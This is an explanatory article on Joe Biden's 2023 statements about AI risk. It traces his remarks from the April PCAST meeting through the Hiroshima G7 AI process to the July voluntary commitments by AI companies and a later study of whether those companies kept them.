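# Joe Biden's public statements on AI risk around the 2023 Hiroshima G7 summit

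## The April 2023 remark and the May meeting with AI company heads

In April 2023 Joe Biden, then president of the United States, said it "remains to be seen" whether artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous. In May he attended the annual summit of the Group of Seven (G7) in Hiroshima, Japan, where the leaders ordered a working process on AI. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part in its summits. On October 30 Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, and the G7 leaders endorsed a voluntary code of conduct that had come out of the Hiroshima process.

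The sudden interest in AI in 2023 was mostly in generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had a million users five days later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks* (2023). Google declared an internal "code red" in response. In March 2023 Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak (a co-founder of Apple) and thousands of others signed an open letter that called for a pause of six months in major AI projects. Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT over data privacy soon afterwards, and on April 4 Canada announced an investigation of OpenAI, according to *AI* (2023), a report by the German broadcaster DW.

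The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had already published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Under its five principles, automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect personal data. People should also get notice and an explanation when such a system affects them, and be able to turn to a human instead. The Blueprint had no enforcement provisions. In the Associated Press (AP) story *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'*, Miller (2023) described it as a call to action for the government.

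At a press briefing on March 30, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre about the pause letter, and she referred him to the Blueprint and to a "comprehensive process" inside the government. Doocy then read out a prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that superhuman AI built under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He also asked whether Biden worried about AI becoming self-aware. Jean-Pierre laughed at the delivery and said the administration was taking the subject "very seriously", but Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* records no answer about Biden's own view, which a reporter asked him about five days later.

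### The PCAST meeting of April 4

Biden made the remark at a meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts that advises the president. Its members included academics and executives from Microsoft and Google, which were then competing over chatbots. Arati Prabhakar, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, chaired it with the chemical engineer Frances Arnold and the geophysicist Maria Zuber. Biden spoke in front of the press from 2:59 to 3:03 p.m. Ambrose (2023) reported for the American Institute of Physics, in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*, that the council then met him in private.

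Most of those four minutes went to prepared remarks. The official transcript, *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors* (2023), opens with Biden joking that the reporters were calm because AI was watching them and reminiscing about PCAST in the Obama years. He then said AI could help against climate change and disease, but "we also have to address the potential risks" to society, the economy and national security. He cited the Blueprint as a way to build in protections from the start. He wanted "appropriate guardrails" for rights, safety and privacy, and he mentioned bias and disinformation.

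The sentence that mattered most for what followed was about companies: in his view it was their responsibility to "make sure their products are safe" before release. This was no improvisation. Jean-Pierre had used almost the same words at that day's briefing, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). Biden offered social media as the warning, a powerful technology that had reached young people without safeguards and harmed their mental health and self-image. He ended with a request to Congress for a privacy law that would do three things:

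- strictly limit the personal data that technology companies collect
- ban advertising targeted at children
- require companies to put health and safety first in what they build

Only the last of these comes close to covering AI products. The first two were aimed at social media, and Biden had already asked for the same law in his State of the Union address. So the duty he placed on AI companies was, for the time being, only his opinion.

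As Biden finished his remarks, a reporter asked twice whether he thought AI was dangerous. He said, "It remains to be seen. It could be."

Those eight words are more noncommittal than the remarks before them but do not contradict them. Biden had also described the risks as "potential" in his prepared text. He had listed things that might go wrong, but he declined to answer yes.

### What the headlines kept

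News outlets quoted different halves of Biden's reply, and someone who saw only the headlines could have thought him either undecided or alarmed. TechSpot's *Biden says that it "remains to be seen" if AI is dangerous* used the first half, which was also the only half DW quoted in its story. SC Media's *Biden remarks AI 'could be' dangerous and needs safety guardrails* used the second. RTÉ ran the headline *Biden warns of potential AI technology dangers* above a story whose first sentence was that the jury was still out. VOA published a Reuters story as *Biden Eyes AI Dangers* (2023).

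The AP's *Biden says tech companies must ensure AI products are safe for individuals* (Miller, 2023) led with the companies' duty instead, which was closer to Biden's intended message. The privacy law, the only measure he asked anyone to enact, appeared in several of the stories but in none of these headlines.

Press reports that people still quote contain two smaller distortions. TechSpot wrote that Biden "added" the line about companies after his answer on danger, and The Washington Times (2023) used the same order. In the transcript, the line about companies comes first, before anyone had asked him a question. The AP also quoted him as saying that AI "also has to address the potential risks", and DW repeated the quotation. The transcript has "we also have to", so the AP's version shifts the responsibility from "we" to the technology.

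Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the AP that the US had taken a more "laissez-faire approach" than Europe and that Biden's remarks would probably not change that, though he credited Biden with "setting the stage for a national dialogue". Reuters reported that AI shares fell steeply on the day of the remarks, with the software company C3.ai down 24 percent. The drop came before Biden's meeting and in a falling market, so it is weak evidence of how investors took his words.

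### The White House meeting of May 4

A month later, the administration invited the heads of AI companies to a meeting. The invitation repeated Biden's expectation that companies make their products safe before release, according to TechCentral's *White House to meet with tech CEOs over AI concerns* (2023). Four chief executives came: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent Alphabet. The administration did not invite Mark Zuckerberg's Meta, although the company was spending heavily on AI. *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited* (Mollman, 2023) quotes an official, via CNN, as saying the meeting was for "companies currently leading in the space", especially in consumer products.

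Vice President Kamala Harris led the meeting. Nine senior officials joined her, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan, White House chief of staff Jeff Zients and Prabhakar. Biden was not listed as a participant. According to the White House readout, he "dropped by" the meeting "to underscore that companies have a fundamental responsibility" to make their products safe and secure.

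The video that Biden posted that day has a different tone. Creative Collaboration's *President Biden meets with AI CEOs at the White House* (2023) quotes him telling the executives that he had come by "to say thanks" and adding, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger." He said he knew they understood that, and hoped they could "educate us as to what you think is most needed to protect society". Both accounts may well be accurate, since he could have said more than the clip contains. But Biden reminds the companies of their duty in the readout, while in the clip, which the critics attacked, he asks them for advice.

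"Enormous danger" is also much stronger than "it could be". It is hard to tell how much Biden's view had changed in a month and how much he was being emphatic in front of a friendly audience. When a reporter asked about his views on AI that afternoon, his press secretary said she had not asked him about them, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). She added that he had received extensive briefings on ChatGPT and "knows how it works".

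According to the White House readout, the discussion covered the need for companies to be more open with policymakers and the public about their systems, the need to evaluate and verify that those systems were safe and did what their makers claimed, and the need to protect them from malicious actors and attacks. As far as the readout shows, the executives promised only to keep talking to the administration. They didn't make specific promises until the voluntary commitments of July. Harris was firmer in her *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (2023), saying that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products, and that she and Biden were prepared to advance "potential new regulations" and support new legislation.

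That morning the administration had announced three measures, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) sets out:

- **Research money.** The National Science Foundation would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes, for a total of 25.
- **A public test.** Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI agreed to let thousands of people examine their models in August at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas.
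- **Rules for the government's own use.** The Office of Management and Budget would publish draft guidance that summer on how federal agencies develop, buy and use AI.

None of the three put a new legal duty on AI developers, though the purchasing rules could influence what companies build for the government. The DEF CON test was a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. On a press call the evening before, a reporter asked whether it would continue as new products came out or was a "one-shot snapshot". The official called it "an important first step" but did not answer the question. The AP reported, in a story carried by the Press Herald, that Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the test was a novel way to find risks but probably less thorough than a prolonged audit.

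### Objections to the guest list

Some researchers objected to the choice of attendees. Timnit Gebru, whom Google had fired in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, described the meeting on Twitter as "a room full of the dudes who gave us the issues". Elizabeth Renieris, an AI ethics researcher at Oxford, echoed Biden's wording, replying that "these are not the people who can tell us" what society most needs for its protection. Brandeis Marshall, an author, proposed a counter-meeting with groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute.

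Officials had a reasonable case for talking to the companies. They could not learn much about these systems without the companies' help, because OpenAI and some others had kept their training data secret. Renieris's point still holds, though, because a company may know best how its model works and still be a poor judge of what the public needs protection from, particularly when the remedy might cost it money.

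Others objected less to the guest list than to the lack of binding rules. Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the announcements "a useful step forward" in the group's *White House Action to Rein In AI a Good First Step*. But he also wanted a law to make the Blueprint's principles enforceable, and a moratorium on deploying new generative AI until regulation was in place. He argued that the companies knew the risks but were in an arms race in which each believed it could not slow down. If he is right, appeals to their responsibility will not do much, because the problem is competition rather than ignorance of the danger.

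The administration had heard a version of both complaints before the executives arrived. A reporter on the press call asked whether it trusted these companies to check their own products, given the history of social media. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), the official avoids saying yes or no. She said the new AI would "demand responsible behavior from all parties" and that the meeting was to discuss how the companies would fulfil their pledges. An official also said the White House was in "constant contact" with nonprofits and academic experts as well as companies.

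The White House then consulted more visibly, holding a listening session with workers about automated monitoring in May. Biden met AI experts and researchers in San Francisco in June. In July Harris received ten leaders of consumer, labor and civil rights organisations, including the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, and AARP, which represents older Americans. According to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023), they described harms already under way: scams aimed at the elderly, a biased algorithm that cost women job interviews, and warehouse workers who skipped breaks because automated trackers monitored them. Harris rejected the "false choice" between innovation and protecting the public.

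This partly answered the objection. The civil society groups were heard, but two months after the chief executives and without Biden. The ten did not include the three researchers who had complained or the groups Marshall had suggested.

### The risks Biden named

In his own recorded words on these two days, Biden named bias, disinformation, and threats to privacy, rights and safety. He also mentioned risks to the economy and national security but did not explain what they were. On May 4 he spoke of "enormous danger" without giving an example.

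Biden's staff were more specific about the risks than he was. The official on the press call mentioned autonomous vehicles, cybersecurity, biased decisions in housing and employment, real-time surveillance, deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio of real people) and job losses from automation. The fact sheet added biosecurity, or protection against biological threats. The May readout attributes concern about jobs and democratic values to Biden and Harris jointly, but neither subject appears in the April transcript or in the words quoted from the video.

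Biden also did not mention AI escaping human control, a fear Doocy had raised with his press secretary in March. He raised it in June, after the Hiroshima summit, when he told Air Force Academy graduates that some scientists worried AI could "overtake human thinking and planning", Fox News reported.

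## What Biden said about AI at Hiroshima and in the month after

Biden left for Japan on May 17, less than two weeks after the White House meeting with the company heads. By then, AI had been moving toward the G7 leaders' agenda for about a month, pushed by both the Japanese hosts and Biden's staff.

### How AI reached the agenda

On April 19, Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, told regional newspaper executives that the G7 leaders would discuss ChatGPT at Hiroshima. "International rules need to be created," he said, according to Reuters' *Japan's Kishida says ChatGPT will be on G7 summit agenda* (2023). The Japan Times (2023) reported the same day that the leaders' joint statement would probably also mention generative AI.

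The G7's digital and technology ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, on April 29 and 30. Their *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) announced plans for further G7 talks on generative AI, suggested topics for those talks, and encouraged the G7 leaders to take note of the ministers' discussions.

Asia News Network (2023), carrying a report by the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, described "very intense" discussions before the ministers agreed. In drafts from mid-April, the G7 countries were to aim for consistent AI rules, and negotiators also considered calling for AI models to be assessed under common standards. The Europeans resisted, apparently fearing that Japan and the US, both wary of regulation, would hold back the EU, which was writing its own AI law. At Japan's initiative, the ministers settled on "interoperability", meaning that each member would keep its own rules but try to make them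 compatible with the others'.

Japan had its own reasons for wanting light rules. *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima* (Sim, 2023) reported that at least six of Kishida's cabinet ministers had publicly promoted the use of ChatGPT. But Kishida had also seen the risks firsthand. On May 9 an AI expert spoke to him in a deepfake of his own voice, which had taken two hours of training to make. On May 15, before the leaders met, Kishida said he wanted a "Hiroshima AI Process".

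Sanger wrote in the New York Times article *Ukraine and China will dominate G-7 summit, but a new threat lurks* that AI "was not on the early agenda" when Kishida invited the other leaders. But OpenAI's new language model had made governments think about disinformation and attacks on critical infrastructure, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, "began calling counterparts to seek a common discussion". Sanger did not date the calls, so they may have come before or after Kishida's April remark.

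The two accounts are compatible. Japan chaired the summit, brokered the ministers' text and named the process, while Sullivan lobbied other governments to have the leaders discuss AI themselves. In *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, Kishida (2024) said he had launched the process, which led to the G7's guiding principles and code of conduct. His account is fair but leaves out Sullivan's calls.

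US officials told Sanger that even a vague discussion might establish the principles that companies are primarily responsible for the safety of their products, as Biden had been saying since April, and that they must disclose what kind of data they trained each system on. Sanger doubted that the leaders could sustain such a conversation, since the group's earlier attempts to discuss cybersecurity had usually ended in platitudes about "public-private partnerships".

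### What Biden told the other leaders

On the flight out, Sullivan briefed reporters on the summit's agenda, covering AI last. He called AI a "substantial topic of conversation" and said Biden "will report out" on the talks with the AI companies, according to the White House transcript.

Biden had a chance to speak about AI on May 19, at the working lunch that opened the summit. The lunch lasted about 80 minutes and also covered the world economy, trade and data flows, according to an official summary in Japanese, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023). The discussion of AI cannot have been long. The leaders agreed that generative AI needed governance in line with G7 values, and that ministers should take it up promptly as the "Hiroshima AI Process" and report results within the year. The summary attributes several statements to Kishida and none to Biden.

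Sullivan briefed the press at 9:25 the next morning. His opening remarks covered Ukraine, economic security, China, clean energy, infrastructure and a side meeting with Australia, India and Japan, but not AI. It came up only because a reporter, at the end of a question about weapons and submarine cables, told him, "you didn't mention the AI discussion".

Sullivan replied that there had been a good one the day before. He said he had been looking ahead to the coming day instead of reading out the previous one, "which I should have done". This only partly explains the omission, because his opening remarks had included other news from the previous day. He had said that Biden told the leaders the US would support training Ukrainian pilots on F-16 fighter jets.

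Sullivan also said that, in the session on the global economy, Biden had told the other leaders about the White House meeting and the government's work with the companies on "a framework that manages the risks while facilitating the opportunities" of AI, according to the White House transcript. He said other leaders had spoken about AI too, and that the leaders had then asked their teams to work out "the right format" for an international discussion of norms and standards. This was vaguer than the summary of the lunch, which already gave the process a name and a deadline. *G7 leaders confirm need for governance of generative AI technology*, a short Reuters story by Swift, had reported both in English on May 19.

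Sullivan was paraphrasing Biden. UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak later said that he and Biden had "a very good conversation" about AI in one of the Hiroshima sessions, so Biden almost certainly did raise the subject. But neither man's account gives Biden's exact words or shows whether he spoke of danger as strongly as he had to the chief executives on May 4.

### What the communiqué ordered

The leaders published their communiqué on May 20. Generative AI takes up a few sentences of a long paragraph on digital policy. In them, the leaders told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process through a G7 working group. The group was to cooperate with two other bodies. One was the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries that had adopted a set of AI principles in 2019. The other was the Global Partnership on AI, which the G7 had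 helped to launch in 2020. The discussions "could include" these topics:

- governance
- intellectual property, including copyright
- transparency
- foreign information manipulation, including disinformation
- responsible use of the technology

The list is nearly the same as the one the ministers had drawn up in Takasaki, with some subtle changes. The ministers had wanted to discuss disinformation, "including foreign information manipulation". The leaders instead made disinformation a part of foreign information manipulation, which on a strict reading left out domestic disinformation. They also changed the timing for taking stock of generative AI from "in the near term" to "immediately".

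The ministers had favoured private sector-led processes for setting technical standards. The leaders dropped that phrase and added that work on AI standards should be "respectful of legally binding frameworks". Both changes suited the EU, which was preparing an AI law, although the text does not show who asked for them.

The deadline is less clear than most news reports suggested. In the English text, the leaders order ministers to establish the process "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year", which could be the deadline for setting it up or for holding the discussions. In the Japanese government's provisional translation, the ministers only have to establish the process within the year. The summary of the lunch gives the stricter deadline that journalists followed, with ministers reporting results by the end of the year.

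The topics do not include Biden's main demand of the companies, that they make sure their products are safe before release. The closest is a general promise, covering all digital technology, to work with technology companies so that "safety and security is prioritized". The Americans' wish for openness about training data fits under transparency, but the leaders did not mention it explicitly.

The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the leaders made clear that AI was a priority but failed to reach "any significant conclusions" about how to handle it. That is right on the substance, since the communiqué was not binding and in it the leaders accepted that approaches to trustworthy AI "may vary across G7 members". But they did give a named group a task and some kind of date, which is more than Sanger had led his readers to expect.

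The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, files the communiqué under Biden's name as the G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G-7) Nations Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023). Biden endorsed it, but it is a negotiated text, and most of its wording on generative AI goes back to the ministers' meeting in April. It is good evidence of what he was willing to accept, but not of what he personally thought about AI.

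### The press conference of May 21

Biden closed his visit with a 39-minute press conference. He did not mention AI in his opening statement or his answers, according to the White House transcript.

Biden began with the debt limit, the legal cap on US federal borrowing. He had dropped visits to Papua New Guinea and Australia to go home and negotiate with Republicans in Congress before the country ran out of room to borrow, and he spent the first minutes saying what he would not accept from them. He then went through the summit's results, including infrastructure in poorer countries, a common approach to China, support for Ukraine and a planned $250 million for pandemic preparedness. The closest he came to AI was a line about protecting "a narrow set of advanced technologies" that mattered for national security. He was talking about keeping them from China and did not discuss what the technology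 might do.

Biden called on five reporters, none of whom asked about AI. They asked about spending cuts and a possible default, Taiwan, sanctions on China's defence minister, and Ukraine's counteroffensive and the F-16s.

AI was a small item for everybody at Hiroshima, despite what Sullivan had said on the plane, so Biden's silence is weak evidence that he did not care much about the subject. Kishida left AI out of his closing statement too, even though the process had been his idea. Kishida's *Press Conference by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio as Chair of the G7* (2023) is mostly about nuclear disarmament and Ukraine, but it also covers food, health and the climate. *G7 Hiroshima Summit* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists nine working sessions and five standalone statements, and none has AI in its title.

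### Three appearances in June

In this period, Biden himself first spoke about AI on June 1, in an address to graduates of the US Air Force Academy in Colorado. He told them that technologies such as AI and 3D printing "could change the character of conflict itself". He then said he had met with leading AI scientists in his office, first giving their number as 12 and then correcting it to eight. "Some are very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning," he said, according to the transcript, *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy* (2023).

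Biden attributed the worry in that sentence to some of the scientists. He did not say that he shared it or that most of them did, and he did not name them or date the meeting. His own, milder conclusion was that AI was "an incredible opportunity, but a lot to deal with". When he told the graduates about the Hiroshima summit later in the speech, he again spoke of Ukraine and China but not of AI.

He went further on June 8, at a White House news conference with Sunak. A BBC reporter asked why the US would not sign a full trade agreement with Britain, and Biden moved from minerals and batteries to "cooperating on data and AI". According to the transcript, *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023), he recalled bringing together AI leaders (he thought there were 13) and said that "the very architects" of the technology were worried about it "getting out of hand".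 He added that some people in the industry were concerned that a machine might begin to think for itself, which he admitted sounded like science fiction.

Up to this point he was reporting other people's fears, as he had a week earlier. But he also said, in his own voice, that AI "has the potential to do great damage if it's not controlled". He acknowledged the danger more plainly here than in April, when he said "it could be", though still with a condition. In the same answer he said AI might cure cancer, and that he doubted there had ever been a potential technological change this fundamental.

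Biden also said, after warning "I'll overstate it", that he was looking for watermarks on everything AI produced, "so we know from whence it comes". A watermark in this sense is a mark built into a text, picture or recording that shows a machine made it. Watermarks would help against disinformation and fakes but would do little about a system that got out of hand, the fear he had just described.

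Sunak had announced that the UK would host the first global summit on AI safety later that year, and Biden said he was looking to Britain to lead in bringing together "a group of nations" in the fall. Biden did not mention the G7's existing work on AI, the Hiroshima AI Process, which he and Sunak had both endorsed less than three weeks before, perhaps out of politeness to a guest who was promoting his own summit. Sunak brought up their conversation in Hiroshima but did not mention the process that came out of it.

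A PBS reporter noted that day that AI leaders had recently warned of a threat to humanity, and asked Sunak how regulating AI would go any differently from the world's efforts on climate change. She seems to have meant the comparison as a caution, but Sunak treated climate diplomacy as a model and said that governments should bring "that same spirit of urgency" to AI.

On June 20 Biden met AI experts at a hotel in San Francisco and spoke in front of the press for about four minutes. *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) mostly repeats what he had told his science advisers in April, including the warning about social media and the request for a privacy law. He said his administration was committed to making sure AI systems were safe before release. He also predicted more technological change in the next ten years than in the last fifty.

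Biden did not mention machines overtaking human thinking, watermarks or the G7, most likely because he was keeping to a prepared text, whereas on June 8 he had been answering a question. He told the experts he wanted to hear more from them because "I have a lot to learn", and asked the press to leave. According to the White House transcript, reporters asked only about his son Hunter's guilty plea on their way out.

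## The July 2023 voluntary commitments

On July 21, 2023, a month after his San Francisco meeting, Biden announced that seven companies had made promises to the White House about how they would develop AI: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them had sent their chief executives to the White House on May 4. The other three were Amazon, the chatbot start-up Inflection, and Meta, which the administration had not invited in May.

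Biden told the executives in the room that he and Harris had met "these leaders" two months earlier and that most of them were back. All four companies from the May meeting had returned, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the only one of the four chief executives from that meeting on the attendance list in *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023* (Smith, 2023). Microsoft, Google and OpenAI sent other senior executives.

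### The eight promises

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) has an introduction by the administration, followed by eight numbered commitments under three headings.

Safety:

1. Red-teaming, both by the company and by independent experts. The testers must give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, models that use tools or control physical systems, models that copy themselves, and social harms such as bias.
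2. Information sharing. The companies "work toward" telling each other and governments about risks and about attempts to get around safeguards, and they set up or join a forum for common safety standards.

Security:

3. Protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model. The companies limit access to staff who need it and watch for threats from insiders.
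4. Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty scheme.

Trust:

5. Watermarks or records of origin for AI-generated sound and images, and tools for checking whether a company's own system made a particular item.
6. Public reports on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety tests and effects on society.
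7. Research on social risks, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Work on using advanced AI against problems such as cancer and climate change, with support for training workers and students and for public understanding of AI.

In June, Biden had asked for watermarks on everything AI produced, but the fifth promise leaves out text, which is most of what chatbots produce. He had also relayed a fear that month of AI "getting out of hand". The companies came closest to addressing that fear when they mentioned models that copy themselves, but they promised only to pay attention to this risk in their tests.

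Since April, Biden had been telling companies to make sure their products were safe before release. The administration's introduction to the commitments presents this as a duty. In the numbered commitments, the companies promise to test their models and report on them, but not to hold back a model that does badly. The first commitment does not specify that red-teaming must come before release, although the sixth implies that order by mentioning tests of a model's "fitness for deployment". Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) similarly pointed out that the companies had to report risks such as bias but not eliminate them, and that they needed no outside group's approval to release a model.

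### Scope, duration and penalties

The commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". They list GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. These commitments therefore excluded every system already available to the public in July 2023.

In September eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. For this round, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best. It probably did so because several of the eight were unlikely ever to build a model more powerful than the industry's best, and would have had few obligations under the July wording. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

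The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The text does not specify which country's regulations would count. It contains no penalties, deadlines or procedure for checking whether a company has kept its promises.

### Biden's speech beside the text

Biden spoke for about five minutes and left without answering a reporter's question about Chinese hacking. He said the commitments "are real, and they're concrete", according to the White House transcript.

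Some of the commitments are fairly concrete. An outsider can check whether a company runs a bug bounty or has published a report on a new model, and the red-teaming commitment lists specific dangers. Others are so loose that it is hard to imagine a company breaking them. In the seventh, the companies "commit generally" to goals such as "advancing privacy" and "protecting children". *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, singled out watermarking as the one measurable promise and complained that the companies could declare success on most of the others without doing much new. This understates how easily the bug bounties and reports can be checked, but it is closer to the text than Biden's description of all the commitments as concrete.

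Biden also said the companies would implement the commitments "immediately". In the published introduction, the companies are "making" the commitments immediately, a weaker claim. Some of the work, such as safety research or tighter control over access to unreleased model weights, could begin that day. But the companies had committed to publish reports only on models released later, and to watermark only systems introduced after the company had developed a watermark.

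His third claim was that safety meant testing systems, assessing their risks and "making the results of these assessments public". The sixth commitment mostly matches this, since the reports should include the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. But he left out an exception: companies publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as it is "responsible" to do so, and they decide for themselves what is responsible. The exception has good reasons behind it, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could itself be dangerous, but a company could also use it to justify withholding an embarrassing result.

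Biden called the commitments "a promising step" but said that managing the risk would "require some new laws, regulations, and oversight". He promised to take executive action in the weeks ahead and to work with both parties in Congress, and he repeated his request for a privacy law. The administration went a little further in its introduction to the text, calling the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

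He also named two subjects that he had not mentioned in April. He said that AI could threaten "our democracy and our values", though it didn't have to, and that it could "disrupt jobs and industries". He did not return to the idea of machines thinking for themselves.

### The link to the G7

Halfway through the speech, after saying that the companies would be critical in steering innovation "with responsibility and safety by design", Biden added that "all the G7 is focusing on the same thing." This seems to be the first time he publicly mentioned the G7's work on AI. The remark was imprecise, since the G7 leaders had so far only ordered a discussion among officials, and Biden did not name that discussion. Near the end he promised to work with allies on "a common international framework to govern the development of AI".

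Biden's staff were more exact than he was in their July 21 fact sheet, which the document archive AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). It says the US seeks to ensure that the commitments "support and complement Japan's leadership of the G-7 Hiroshima Process", which it describes as "a critical forum for developing shared principles" for governing AI. The same sentence gives equal weight to Britain's planned AI safety summit and India's chairmanship of the Global Partnership on AI.

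The administration also said it had consulted 20 governments about the commitments. These were the other six G7 countries, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Nigeria, Kenya, Mexico, Brazil, Chile, India, Singapore, South Korea, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand. The list includes four EU member states but not the EU itself. The fact sheet does not specify what the governments were shown or whether the companies changed anything as a result.

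In the introduction to the commitments, the administration said it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct", a phrase that Biden did not use and that does not appear in the fact sheet. The G7 leaders had not included a code of conduct among the topics they listed in May. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo took up the idea the following week in a Financial Times article, *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*. They wrote that the US would work through the Hiroshima process over the coming weeks "to expand and internationalise these commitments", and that action led by the G7 "could inform" a code of conduct for companies and governments and common regulatory principles for states.

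Blinken and Raimondo made the clearest statement in July of what Washington wanted from the G7. The United States had a finished text that the leading companies had accepted, while the G7 process had a list of topics but no text. The two secretaries proposed using the American text to fill that gap, though their phrase "could inform" committed nobody to doing so. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) dropped that hedge and described the commitments as complementing Japan's leadership of the process.

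### "Every lever that we have"

The main criticism was that nobody could enforce the promises. James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media said in O'Brien and Miller's AP story *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) that many tech companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. In *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked Congress and federal regulators for "meaningful, enforceable guardrails".

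White House chief of staff Jeff Zients responded to the charge in an NPR interview. He said the administration would use "every lever that we have" to enforce the commitments and that legislation was also necessary, according to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). He did not specify which levers. One possibility was the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and might treat a broken public promise as deception. But a promise to "work toward" something is a poor basis for such a case. Zients largely conceded the point in Axios's *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), saying the government would need legislation to have "the regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable".

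Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, offered a better defence from outside the administration in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments are a Game Changer* (2023). She granted that it was easy to call the commitments too weak, vague and late, but argued that in the US, where party politics often blocks AI legislation, they "may well be the strongest possible steps". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments were a valuable first step but had to lead to binding regulation. Biden had said nearly the same. Officials and critics disagreed more about how much credit the promises deserved in the meantime than about whether they were sufficient.

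Critics also questioned who benefited. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that companies with a financial stake should join the conversation but "should not be leading" it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, thought large firms liked such agreements because they could shape the rules before newcomers had a say. The signatories added in September were all companies too.

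### Did the companies keep their promises?

The first checks on the commitments came a year later. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, who thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. He said OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, and Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether a model could copy itself, one of the dangers listed in the July commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

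The fullest study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers. The researchers then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had itself published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

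The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, last with 13. The seven companies from July 2023 averaged 69 percent and the eight from September 45. For the original seven, Wang and colleagues give these scores, in percent:

| Company | Overall | Red-teaming | Weight security | Outside reporting of flaws | Public reports |
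| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 71 |
| Anthropic | 80 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| Google | 77 | 67 | 33 | 50 | 86 |
| Microsoft | 73 | 33 | 67 | 100 | 71 |
| Amazon | 67 | 33 | 33 | 50 | 86 |
| Meta | 67 | 67 | 0 | 50 | 71 |
| Inflection | 37 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 43 |

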